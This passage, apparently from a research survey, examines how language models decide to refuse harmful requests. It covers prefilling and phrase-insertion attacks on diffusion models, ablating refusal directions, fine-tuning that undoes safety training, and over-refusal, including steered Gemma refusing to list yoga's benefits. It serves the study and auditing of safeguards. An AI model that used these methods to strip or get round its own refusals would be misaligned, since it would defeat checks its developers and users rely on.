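| One quarter of the way in | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that early steps strongly affect safety wherever the words appear. This fits the result for LLaDA, whose rate fell by half even when the refusal came near the end. In Dream, a refusal in that position changed the rate by only six points. The true effects may be smaller in both models, because the judge scored the inserted refusal as part of the reply, and refusal wording can mislead guard models. The test also didn't compare the refusal with a neutral phrase.

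The position of a phrase matters even when a model can write in any order. In the chat versions, an agreeable phrase at the start raised the attack success rate from 1.3% to 93.9% in LLaDA and from 1.9% to 74.1% in Dream. When the same phrase appeared three quarters of the way in, the rate rose to 29.7% in LLaDA but only 5.1% in Dream.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the leading candidate for at least one of the first 16 positions at some step, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of its safe replies. The first figure includes replies where a refusal word led even once, so the duration of this signal is more informative. It lasted an average of 7 consecutive steps in unsafe replies and 21 in safe ones.

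Wang, Shi and colleagues used this difference to design a decoding rule that keeps a refusal word once it has remained a strong candidate for several early steps. On HarmBench, the rule lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification hardly changed, but neither task tests whether the rule causes over-refusal.

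### Additions to a test suite

An auditor who has tested a model only with open questions and default settings could add the following checks.

1. Ask each hazardous question in open form, with options but no letter instruction, and with the letter instruction. Report refusal rates for all three and accuracy for the last, and do not average them into one safety score. Test any other fixed format that the product uses, such as yes-or-no answers, in the same way, since the results for letters may not apply to it.
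2. For a reasoning model, save the trace and the final answer separately and label both. If the software allows prefilling, compare the model's usual opening with a neutral one and one that mentions safety. Try each with different spacing, which changed Olmo's refusal rate by 44 points.
3. Test greedy decoding and the highest temperature that users can select, with at least ten replies per prompt at the high temperature. Report both the share of replies that refuse and the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal. Count garbled replies separately.
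4. For a diffusion model, save the intermediate steps and have the judge read the whole reply, because harmful text can come before a refusal.
5. Include harmless prompts in every format that allows a written answer, to detect over-refusal.

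## Finding where in the network refusal is decided

Qwen2.5-7B often still refuses when random sampling makes it start without its usual stem, so the stem alone probably does not produce the refusal. Researchers look for the rest of the explanation in the model's activations. Before the first word of a reply, these could represent at least three things: that the request is harmful, that the reply will be a refusal, and which words the reply will start with. The three usually occur together. For example, a request for help with a burglary is harmful, leads to a refusal and makes "I" the likely first token, so a pattern in the activations for such requests could represent any of them.

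Each possibility needs its own test.

| What the activations may represent | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | Train a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations | It may detect topics or alarming words, or information that the model never uses |
| The reply will be a refusal | Remove or add part of the activations and judge the whole reply | The change may affect only the first words, or damage the model in general |
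| The refusal will use certain words | Convert the activations into predictions of the next token | A word may become predictable long after the model has settled on refusing |

The classifier is usually a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

### Reading words from earlier layers

The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns the last activation into token probabilities, to the activation at an earlier layer. A token that ranks first there, such as "sorry", would be the most probable next token if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged.

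*Refusal-Gated Decoding* includes such a readout for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, or blocks, numbered from 0. The researchers took 17 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", and tracked the rank of "sorry" through the network. It ranked first in none of the replies at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23. The word that begins the explicit refusal, such as "cannot", was less regular and ranked first in 10 of the 17 replies at block 22.

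"Sorry" becomes the leading prediction about four fifths of the way through the network. The researchers warn that this does not locate the decision to refuse. "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, after "I'm", and nearly all the model's refusals of these prompts continue from "I'm" in the same way. The readout therefore shows the layer at which the model predicts the next word of a refusal it has already begun. An earlier layer could also represent the decision in a form that doesn't resemble any word, which the lens would not detect.

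Information about harm is available much earlier. In the same model, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished ten categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, with an average AUROC of 0.903 at block 0 and 0.937 at block 22. Part of this performance may come from topic recognition, because requests about weapons and requests about personal data use different vocabulary.

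In reasoning models, the lens can be misleading. Yang and colleagues traced "I" and "Sorry" through the layers at the start of responses to harmful prompts. Both words fell in rank in the deep layers, whether or not the model later refused, while "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top. In one readout of the last layer, these two had 55% and 45% of the probability. Anyone looking for the decision at this position would expect the model to comply, even when it went on to refuse.

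### Which parts of the network produce the refusal words

Some studies reduce a model's leaning towards refusal to a single number. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares a list of refusal openers, such as "I" and "Sorry", with a list of compliance openers, such as "Sure" and "Here". Its score is equivalent to

refusal score = ln(total probability of refusal openers / total probability of compliance openers)

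If the refusal openers have a total probability of 0.96 and the compliance openers 0.01, the score is ln 96, or about 4.6. A score of 0 means the two sets are equally likely. The score suits Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models in that study, because all 300 of its refusals begin with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers begins with "I". The researchers still report full replies separately, because an intervention that changes the score doesn't necessarily change the rest of the reply.

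Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used the logit lens to calculate a score of this kind throughout the network. In 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they measured how much more each component raised the score for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Attention carried the clearer information about harm, especially in the early layers. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the small networks that process each position separately, accounted for most of the increase in the score. In the chat models, a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions came from the last quarter of the layers, compared with 23% in the base models. Probes detected harm about as well in the base models, so later training seems to add the refusal words more than the ability to recognize harm.

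When the researchers altered attention in earlier layers, the refusal score shifted. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of this shift, and restoring the later attention outputs removed much less. Attention therefore seems to affect the refusal words largely through the later MLPs.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B by a different method. The parts of the MLPs that mattered most for refusal were mainly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between. This would fit a model that recognizes harmful requests in its early layers and settles the wording of the refusal late. But the search covered only MLPs, so it could have missed a decision that depends on attention in the middle layers.

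Weng and colleagues also measured the score throughout the chains of thought of six reasoning models. The MLPs' contribution stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. It was almost as high (13.9) at the same point with reasoning switched off. This shows when the refusal words become likely, but refusal could have been decided much earlier. Halfway through a chain of thought, neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next word, so the score would be uninformative there even if refusal had already been decided.

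### The refusal direction as a causal test

The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Researchers can compute this difference of means at any layer and token position. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference would be (2, 0), so the direction would involve only the first number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them.

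Like a probe, this definition establishes only a correlation, since a network can contain information that never influences its output. To test for influence, researchers ablate the direction, meaning they remove the part of each activation that lies along it, and check whether the model still refuses. If refusals disappear while everything else works as before, the model was relying on that part. Researchers can also add the direction during harmless requests to test whether more of it is enough to cause a refusal.

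Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that it was unable to provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

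The researchers identified refusals by string matching, which would count nonsense as a non-refusal, so they also checked for harmful content with a guard model, Llama Guard 2. The unsafe answers show that the models were still working.

The direction mattered more in some models than in others, however. On HarmBench, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests with the direction removed, but to only 4.4% with the direction still removed and its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, added. Something other than this direction can evidently keep most of Llama-2's replies safe. For Qwen-72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (79.2% without it and 78.0% with it). Arditi and colleagues found that the text of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the models, and suggest that the two families respond differently to system instructions.

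The test also doesn't show what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, harmfulness, whether the model will refuse, and the first word of the reply. A difference of means combines all of these, and ablation removes them together.

### Separating harm from refusal

Requests that a model handles wrongly are useful for telling harm and refusal apart, because one occurs without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They examined activations at the last token of the request and at the last template marker before the reply. For each request they calculated

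*s* = similarity to the average refused harmful request − similarity to the average answered harmless request

where similarity is cosine similarity. A request with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 gets a score of 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, the score mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests resembled other harmful ones even when the model went on to answer them. By the last template marker, the score mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse, and harmless requests that it was about to refuse resembled the refused harmful ones. The model seems to represent harm by the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

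Removing the template markers that follow the request lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This fits the idea that refusal is decided at the markers. But the models still refused most harmful requests, and some of the drop may have occurred because prompts without markers were rare in training.

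Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either one to harmless requests could cause refusals. To tell the two effects apart, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm. For "how to kill the lights in my room?", the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed models towards replies such as "Certainly", but models still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added.

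The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request, because a general tendency to refuse would be unlikely to produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a common way to refuse. The refusal direction could raise the probability of "No" even while making the request seem more harmful.

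Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also separate recognition from refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The recognition and refusal directions are nearly opposite in the early layers (cosine similarity of about −0.9) but hardly more related than random directions in the deep layers. The researchers also pushed each model along its recognition direction while it answered 100 ambiguous prompts.

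| Model | Prompts it interpreted as harmful | Share of these that it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition of harm can change without triggering refusal. This is true of Llama, which usually gave harmful content with a warning. But Mistral and Qwen refused almost every prompt they interpreted as harmful. In these two models, recognition seems to lead to refusal, even though recognition and refusal have different directions.

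### Harmful requests without alarming words

A model could also refuse because of words such as "kill" or "bomb" without recognising harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately, with 120 prompts in each of four groups. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate, measured by string matching, and the average score from a linear probe trained to detect harm.

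| Prompts | Refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

The model refused 100% of the harmful prompts both with and without alarming words, so it did not need those words to refuse. Both groups of prompts came from the same benchmark, AdvBench, so a difference in source cannot explain the result. But because the model already refused every harmful prompt without alarming words, the test could not show whether adding them increases refusals. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, so the words had a small effect.

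The 59% for harmless prompts with alarming words is an upper limit on what those words contribute, because the two groups of harmless prompts differ in more than vocabulary. The prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and the plain ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

These mistaken refusals had also misled Kwon in an earlier analysis, where the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This seemed to show that refusal used a feature separate from harm. The two-by-two test suggested instead that the refusal direction had partly captured alarming words, because XSTest's harmless prompts provoke so many refusals, so Kwon withdrew the claim. Zhao and colleagues' evidence does not depend on this comparison alone, since they also changed the model's answer to a question about harm. However, they too used XSTest for their mistakenly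 refused prompts.

### Several directions and backup features

Models also refuse requests that they can't fulfill, that treat them as a person, or that leave out necessary information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction in Gemma-2-9B for each of 11 sets of prompts, including sets of these requests. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so most of these directions are distinct but related. Refusals of harmful content resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

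Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike. Similar results are expected at high strength, where the model refuses almost everything, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was broadly similar at lower strengths too. The directions differed more in style. Some made the model cite a policy, and others made it ask for missing information or politely deflect.

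Removing a direction revealed more of a difference. When the researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, the model almost stopped refusing those requests, but it still refused four other kinds of prompt at rates of roughly 30% to 50%. The researchers had balanced their main test set so that the unmodified model refused 50% of the prompts it should refuse. If the rates for these four kinds also started at 50%, at least 60% of the refusals remained. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly.

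One direction can therefore control many refusals without being their only cause. *C-ΔΘ* suggests that refusals of different kinds of harmful requests rely on many of the same MLP channels. For each of five categories of harm, its researchers selected the 20% of channels that mattered most for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. For any two categories, an average of 57% of the channels selected for either one were selected for both, compared with about 11% for random selections. Some of the overlap could come from channels that matter for almost any reply.

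Even among harmful requests, a single direction may not be enough to predict which ones a model refuses. Kwon compared 41 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused with 29 that it answered under the same conditions. The best single direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe on the whole activation reached about 0.85. With only 70 requests, the size of this gap is uncertain, and in SmolLM2 a single direction did as well as the full probe. These results need not contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, who compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so that harm was part of the contrast.

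Researchers can examine refusal in more detail with sparse autoencoders. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes one as a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Because so few are active, people can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers can also switch off chosen features and see whether the model still refuses.

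In the peer-reviewed version of that study, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features that a refusal depends on. They found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones. This complicates ablation as a test, because a model that still refuses after researchers remove a feature may have been using that feature until a dormant one took over.

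### A decision, or only the coming stem?

Adding a direction could cause a refusal just by making a refusal stem more likely, after which the model would continue the text as usual. Gemma's reply about yoga doesn't rule this out, because once a model has written that it is unable to explain the benefits of yoga, a made-up danger is a natural way to finish the sentence.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) examined this problem in refusals for lack of knowledge. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, nearly always beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei trained a linear probe on the activation just before the reply to separate the refusals from the wrong answers. All the refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, and those questions nearly always named a year, so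 much of the difference could be predicted from the wording alone. The probe was still 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the questions.

Kazei then applied the model's final step to the probe's direction, as the logit lens does to an activation. The ten highest-ranking tokens were all forms of "as". The direction that best separated refusals from wrong answers therefore also predicted the opening word.

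To find out whether this direction did anything else, Kazei pushed the model's activation along it once, just before the reply, on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. The size of the push is given relative to the average size of the activation.

| Push | Replies with a refusal opening | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
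| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Pushing the activations could make nearly every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals. In the others, the model wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then answered. When Kazei supplied the opening words without pushing the activations, about a third of the replies again became refusals. The push therefore had no visible effect beyond producing the opening.

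Two other ways of finding a refusal direction, one from a sparse-autoencoder feature and one by direct optimisation, gave the same result, although the three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Quite different directions can evidently act through the same first token, which may partly explain why the 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B had such similar effects on refusal rates.

Pushing the opposite way reduced refusals from 100% to 17% on questions the model had declined, and 77% of the replies were wrong answers. Questions it had answered correctly were almost unaffected. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model starts to decline, without changing what it knows.

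The result may not extend to other models or to refusals of harmful requests. With 30 questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the push and the supplied opening. Kazei also intervened at the last layer, where activations are presumably close to words. In Gemma-2-2B, a push at layer 19 that was no larger than the average activation turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Kazei did not test whether these directions match those for harmful requests.

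"As of" is also an unusually weak stem, because an answer can easily follow it. "I apologize, but I cannot" is much stronger. When Qi and colleagues started replies with it, even base models rarely produced harmful ones. With a stem that strong, supplying the words and pushing along a direction would both produce refusals almost every time, so comparing them would reveal little.

Other evidence links the late layers to wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into parts and removed the one associated with harmful content. At layer 31, this changed some replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". These are individual examples, but they show that a late part of the direction can affect how a reply objects to the request.

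*Refusal-Gated Decoding* found something similar with sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen2.5-7B. A feature at block 27, the last one, was active at 56% of the first four positions when a randomly sampled reply repeated the model's usual opening, and at 26% when the reply began with a different refusal phrase. For a feature at block 19, the difference was smaller (35% and 25%). The late feature's activity is strongly correlated with the exact opening, but the words the model has just written also affect the activations.

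A better test of how the model refuses harmful requests would add the refusal direction to its activations on harmless ones and block its common refusal stems. If the model then declined in unfamiliar words, the direction would have to represent more than the stem. If it answered normally, the direction would probably work mainly by making those stems likely. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers, because a direction at layer 12 could represent the decision to refuse, while one at layer 31 could represent only the wording.

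## Tracing the phrases back to training

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies, so its refusal stems may come from those examples. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied the wording is in three collections of safety examples: WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and the safety part of the Tülu 3 training data. It compared about 100,000 replies from each with 100,000 from the rest of Tülu 3. The table gives the results for the replies without the prompts, since training computes the loss only on the replies.

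| Measure | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Tülu 3, safety | Tülu 3, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single tokens | 9.18 | 11.11 | 10.05 | 12.05 |
| Distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, as a share of all pairs | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Different tokens in a 50-token segment | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

This entropy uses the same formula as the one for phrase families above, but covers every token in the replies. If the values are in bits, WildJailbreak's replies are as varied as text that uses 580 tokens equally often, compared with about 4,200 tokens for the ordinary replies.

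The first two rows probably exaggerate the difference. The most common three-token sequences in the ordinary replies include Spanish phrases such as "sin embargo" ("however"), and mixing languages increases entropy. The share of distinct pairs also falls as a collection gets longer, because pairs recur, and the researchers matched the number of replies but not their length. The last row largely avoids both problems and has a smaller gap, with 32 to 34 different tokens against 38. Safety replies are more repetitive than ordinary ones, but by less than the 4.8% suggests. The paper's introduction also presents that figure as the average of the three collections, but it is for WildJailbreak alone, and the average is 10.1%.

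Refusal stems are among the most common phrases in two collections of safety data. The most frequent three-token sequence is "I'm sorry" in the safety part of Tülu 3, with 5,062 occurrences, and "I cannot" in WildGuardMix, with 4,448. If these counts cover all 100,000 or so replies, neither phrase appears in more than about 5% of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat used one of two stems in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions. Its training data is not public and may have been more uniform, but neither of these collections is nearly that repetitive.

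Labunets found a similar gap in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For some prompts in that study, the example refusals had up to 16 different first tokens. The model's own refusals of the same prompts had much less varied openings.

Something in training or decoding must therefore narrow the choice. Greedy decoding does, but training also narrows first tokens in general. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined how models begin answers to problems with checkable solutions. A base model spread its probability over many first tokens, and instruction tuning made the distribution extremely concentrated. Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one token, although its answers were about equally accurate when the researchers made it start with any of its 20 most likely tokens. A dominant opening is thus a common result of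 training a chat model, and refusals are one case.

### What more safety data does to the activations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether safety examples change a model's activations. Their tool, FlowLens, records the activation at the last token of each prompt in every layer. It then uses principal component analysis to rank perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them. They estimated that the activations vary along about three dimensions, so they tracked the third direction.

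Each model is a copy of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, with a different share of safety examples. The alignment score is the absolute cosine similarity between a model's third direction and the third direction of the model trained without safety examples.

| Share of safety examples | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
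| Reported false refusals on XSTest | 63% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 86% |

A score of 0.82 corresponds to a rotation of about 35 degrees. Other kinds of specialised data had less effect. In a separate comparison with a shared reference, a model trained only on safety examples scored 0.84, while models trained on general data scored above 0.98. But safety examples differ from other data in both subject and wording, and the researchers did not vary the wording while keeping the prompts fixed, so either difference could have caused the rotation.

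The false-refusal figures are hard to believe, because a model trained without any safety examples would be unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless prompts. The row may measure something else, since the paper describes the measure as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts" and elsewhere marks higher false-refusal scores as better.

The proposed mechanism is also unclear. Liu and colleagues attribute false refusals to activations that vary along too few directions, and they report that an extra training term reduced false refusals by more than 35 percentage points. They say in the abstract that this term penalises concentration in a few directions, but the published formula rewards it. The study is reasonable evidence that safety data changes the activations, but weak evidence that repeated phrases cause over-refusal.

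### Shallow alignment

If training mainly taught a model how to begin its refusals, the trained model and its base model should differ most at the start of a reply. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For request *x* and position *k* in a given reply *y*, it is

KL at *k* = Σ P_trained(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) × ln [P_trained(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) / P_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁)]

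where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ.

Suppose the probability that a reply begins with "I" is 0.92 in the trained model and 0.10 in the base model. If we group all other tokens together, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.10) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.90) = 1.85. After "I cannot", the probability of a verb that continues the refusal is 0.95 in the trained model and 0.90 in the base model, so the divergence is only 0.02.

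Qi and colleagues calculated this for the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote harmful answers to their 330 instructions, and they gave both versions of each model the same answer up to each position. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After the first few words of a harmful answer, the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

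The divergence was measured along harmful answers, so the result shows that safety training did little to make the models abandon such an answer once they had begun it. It does not show whether training changed how the models complete a refusal, which would require measuring the divergence along refusals.

Qi and colleagues reversed the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. The loss, its gradient, and the divergence from the original chat model were all largest at the first few tokens, the same positions that safety training affected.

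Newer training methods can produce a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it decides how to handle the request. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the answer. Divergence also rises when training changes the style of the text, so a high value doesn't prove that a model is safer. But these results show that the concentration of changes at the first tokens depends on how developers train the model.

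### Why changing the first tokens is enough

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its token probabilities, so lowering any one of them lowers the total. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and completes it, once started, with probability 0.8, for an overall probability of 40%. If training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability drops to 0.08%, but the model will still complete four out of five harmful answers that someone else starts for it. Qi and colleagues use an extreme version of this example, in which the first probability is 0 and the second is 1.

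The same shortcut works for learning refusals. The loss on an example refusal is the sum of −ln(probability) over its tokens. Imagine a ten-token refusal to which the base model gives these probabilities:

| Tokens | Probability of each | Loss before training | Loss if training raises only the first two to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Third to tenth | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
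| Total | | 8.69 | 1.89 |

Changing two of the ten tokens removes 78% of the loss, because the base model could already predict most of the rest.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a proof about gradients, which set the direction and size of the changes training makes to the model's parameters. They assume that, after some position in a reply, the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. They show that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then less than *C* × √(2ε), where *C* is a constant that limits how quickly the model's scores can change. If ε is 0.02, this limit is 0.2*C*. Later tokens therefore contribute little to the first update and stay predictable after it, so the same argument applies to the next update, as long as the updates are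 small. The proof covers both SFT and DPO.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence Lyu and colleagues give for it. They measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory predicts, but they describe the typical level as around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit becomes *C* itself, so it suppresses nothing. They present the measurement as support for a softer version of the assumption. That version makes it plausible that early tokens get more of the training signal per token, but it does not show that the many later tokens together get less.

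Other explanations depend on the replies used in training. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example replies have no reason to begin a refusal with half of a harmful answer, so SFT never teaches the model to recover from one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores replies that the chat model generates. Once the chat model nearly always opens with a refusal, training has almost no harmful text to penalise later in the reply.

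Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a proof that the gradient concentrates on the positions where the harmfulness of a reply is decided and vanishes after them. Intuitively, if the first five tokens already settle whether a reply will be harmful, changing the sixth cannot affect the outcome. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead argues that early tokens get stronger gradients in SFT, RLHF and DPO because they depend on less preceding text. That would apply to any reply, whether or not it concerns safety. The explanation by Lyu and colleagues applies only where the base model can easily predict the later text.

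Preference data may add to the effect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the replies in preference data at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. They conclude that the signal that distinguishes a preferred reply often lies in its early tokens. I would expect this when one reply refuses and the other complies, since the two usually differ from the first word.

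### How a shared first token lines up the updates

These arguments explain why training would change the start of a reply most. Labunets also asks why so many refusals would then depend on a single direction in the activations, and proposes that training examples with the same first token push the activations the same way.

Let *h* be the last-layer activation just before the first token of the reply. The model has an output vector *w* for every token in its vocabulary, and these vectors are the columns of the matrix *W*. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with *h*, plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into a list of probabilities *p*.

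1. The loss on the first token is −ln *p*(*r*), where *r* is the first token of the example refusal. This equals the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated scores, minus the score of *r*.
2. Let *e* be a list with a 1 for token *r* and a 0 for every other token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is then *p* − *e*. It is negative for *r*, whose score should rise, and positive for all other tokens.
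3. Since the scores depend on *h* through *W*, the gradient with respect to the activation is *g* = *W*(*p* − *e*), or *Wp* − *w*ᵣ.
4. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation along *w*ᵣ − *Wp*, towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average of the output vectors that the model currently predicts.
5. If every refusal starts with "I", the vector *w*ᵣ is the same in every example. Only *Wp* differs from one request to another.

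A model with three possible first tokens and two-dimensional activations illustrates the effect. Its output vectors are (2, 0) for "I", (0, 2) for "Sorry" and (−1, −1) for "To". The last two columns of the table show the push on the activation.

| Request | Predicted "I", "Sorry", "To" | Refusal starts with "I" | Refusal starts with "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (2.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 2.6) |
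| B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | (2.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 1.7) |

If both refusals start with "I", the two pushes point in nearly the same direction, and the matrix with one push per row has a stable rank of 1.03. The stable rank rises to 1.30 if A's refusal starts with "I" and B's with "Sorry", because the pushes then differ much more.

A shared first token does not guarantee a single direction. The term *Wp* can partly cancel *w*ᵣ or add directions of its own if the model's predictions vary a lot between requests. The gradient also shows only which change in the activation would reduce the loss, whereas training changes the weights, and the same weight change affects each prompt's activation differently. Labunets therefore also measured the actual effect by making one small weight update for a single example, recording how the activation changed, and restoring the weights before the next example.

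It is also unclear whether the pattern reaches the middle layers, where ablating the refusal direction works best. Labunets proves that it would if the gradients of all examples passed back through the same matrix and that matrix stretched all directions by similar amounts. If the matrix's largest stretch is κ times its smallest, the stable rank can change by a factor of at most κ². This guarantee weakens with each layer. With κ = 1.5 at each of eight layers, it allows the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 600. In a real model the matrix also differs between prompts, so answering the question requires measurements.

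### Tests on OLMo 2

Labunets tested the argument on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The first test compared two sets of vectors for 60 prompts from each of seven data sets. One set contained the activation changes from the small weight updates. The other contained each harmful prompt's activation minus the average activation for harmless prompts. The average of these differences is the refusal direction.

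When the updates trained the model on its own refusals, both sets had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would allow up to 60. Their stable ranks were also close to each other in most layers. On average, the updates moved the activations along the refusal direction, most clearly at layer 7, where their leading direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Random directions would have a similarity close to 0, so the two directions are related but far from identical.

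Labunets repeated the measurement with two other kinds of target, random English tokens and the replies the model gave with its refusal direction ablated. Both moved the activations the opposite way. Random tokens don't comply with anything, so part of this direction may simply represent whether the reply will start with the usual word. That would fit Kazei's finding that a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B also predicted the opening word.

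The match is weaker once the average is removed, leaving only the differences between prompts. At layer 15, these differences overlapped more for refusals than for the two other targets in every data set. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the data set than on the kind of target. The updates thus explain the shared direction better than how refusals of different prompts vary around it. A low stable rank could also have a simpler cause. Any large, consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts, such as their topics, would give the second set one dominant direction.

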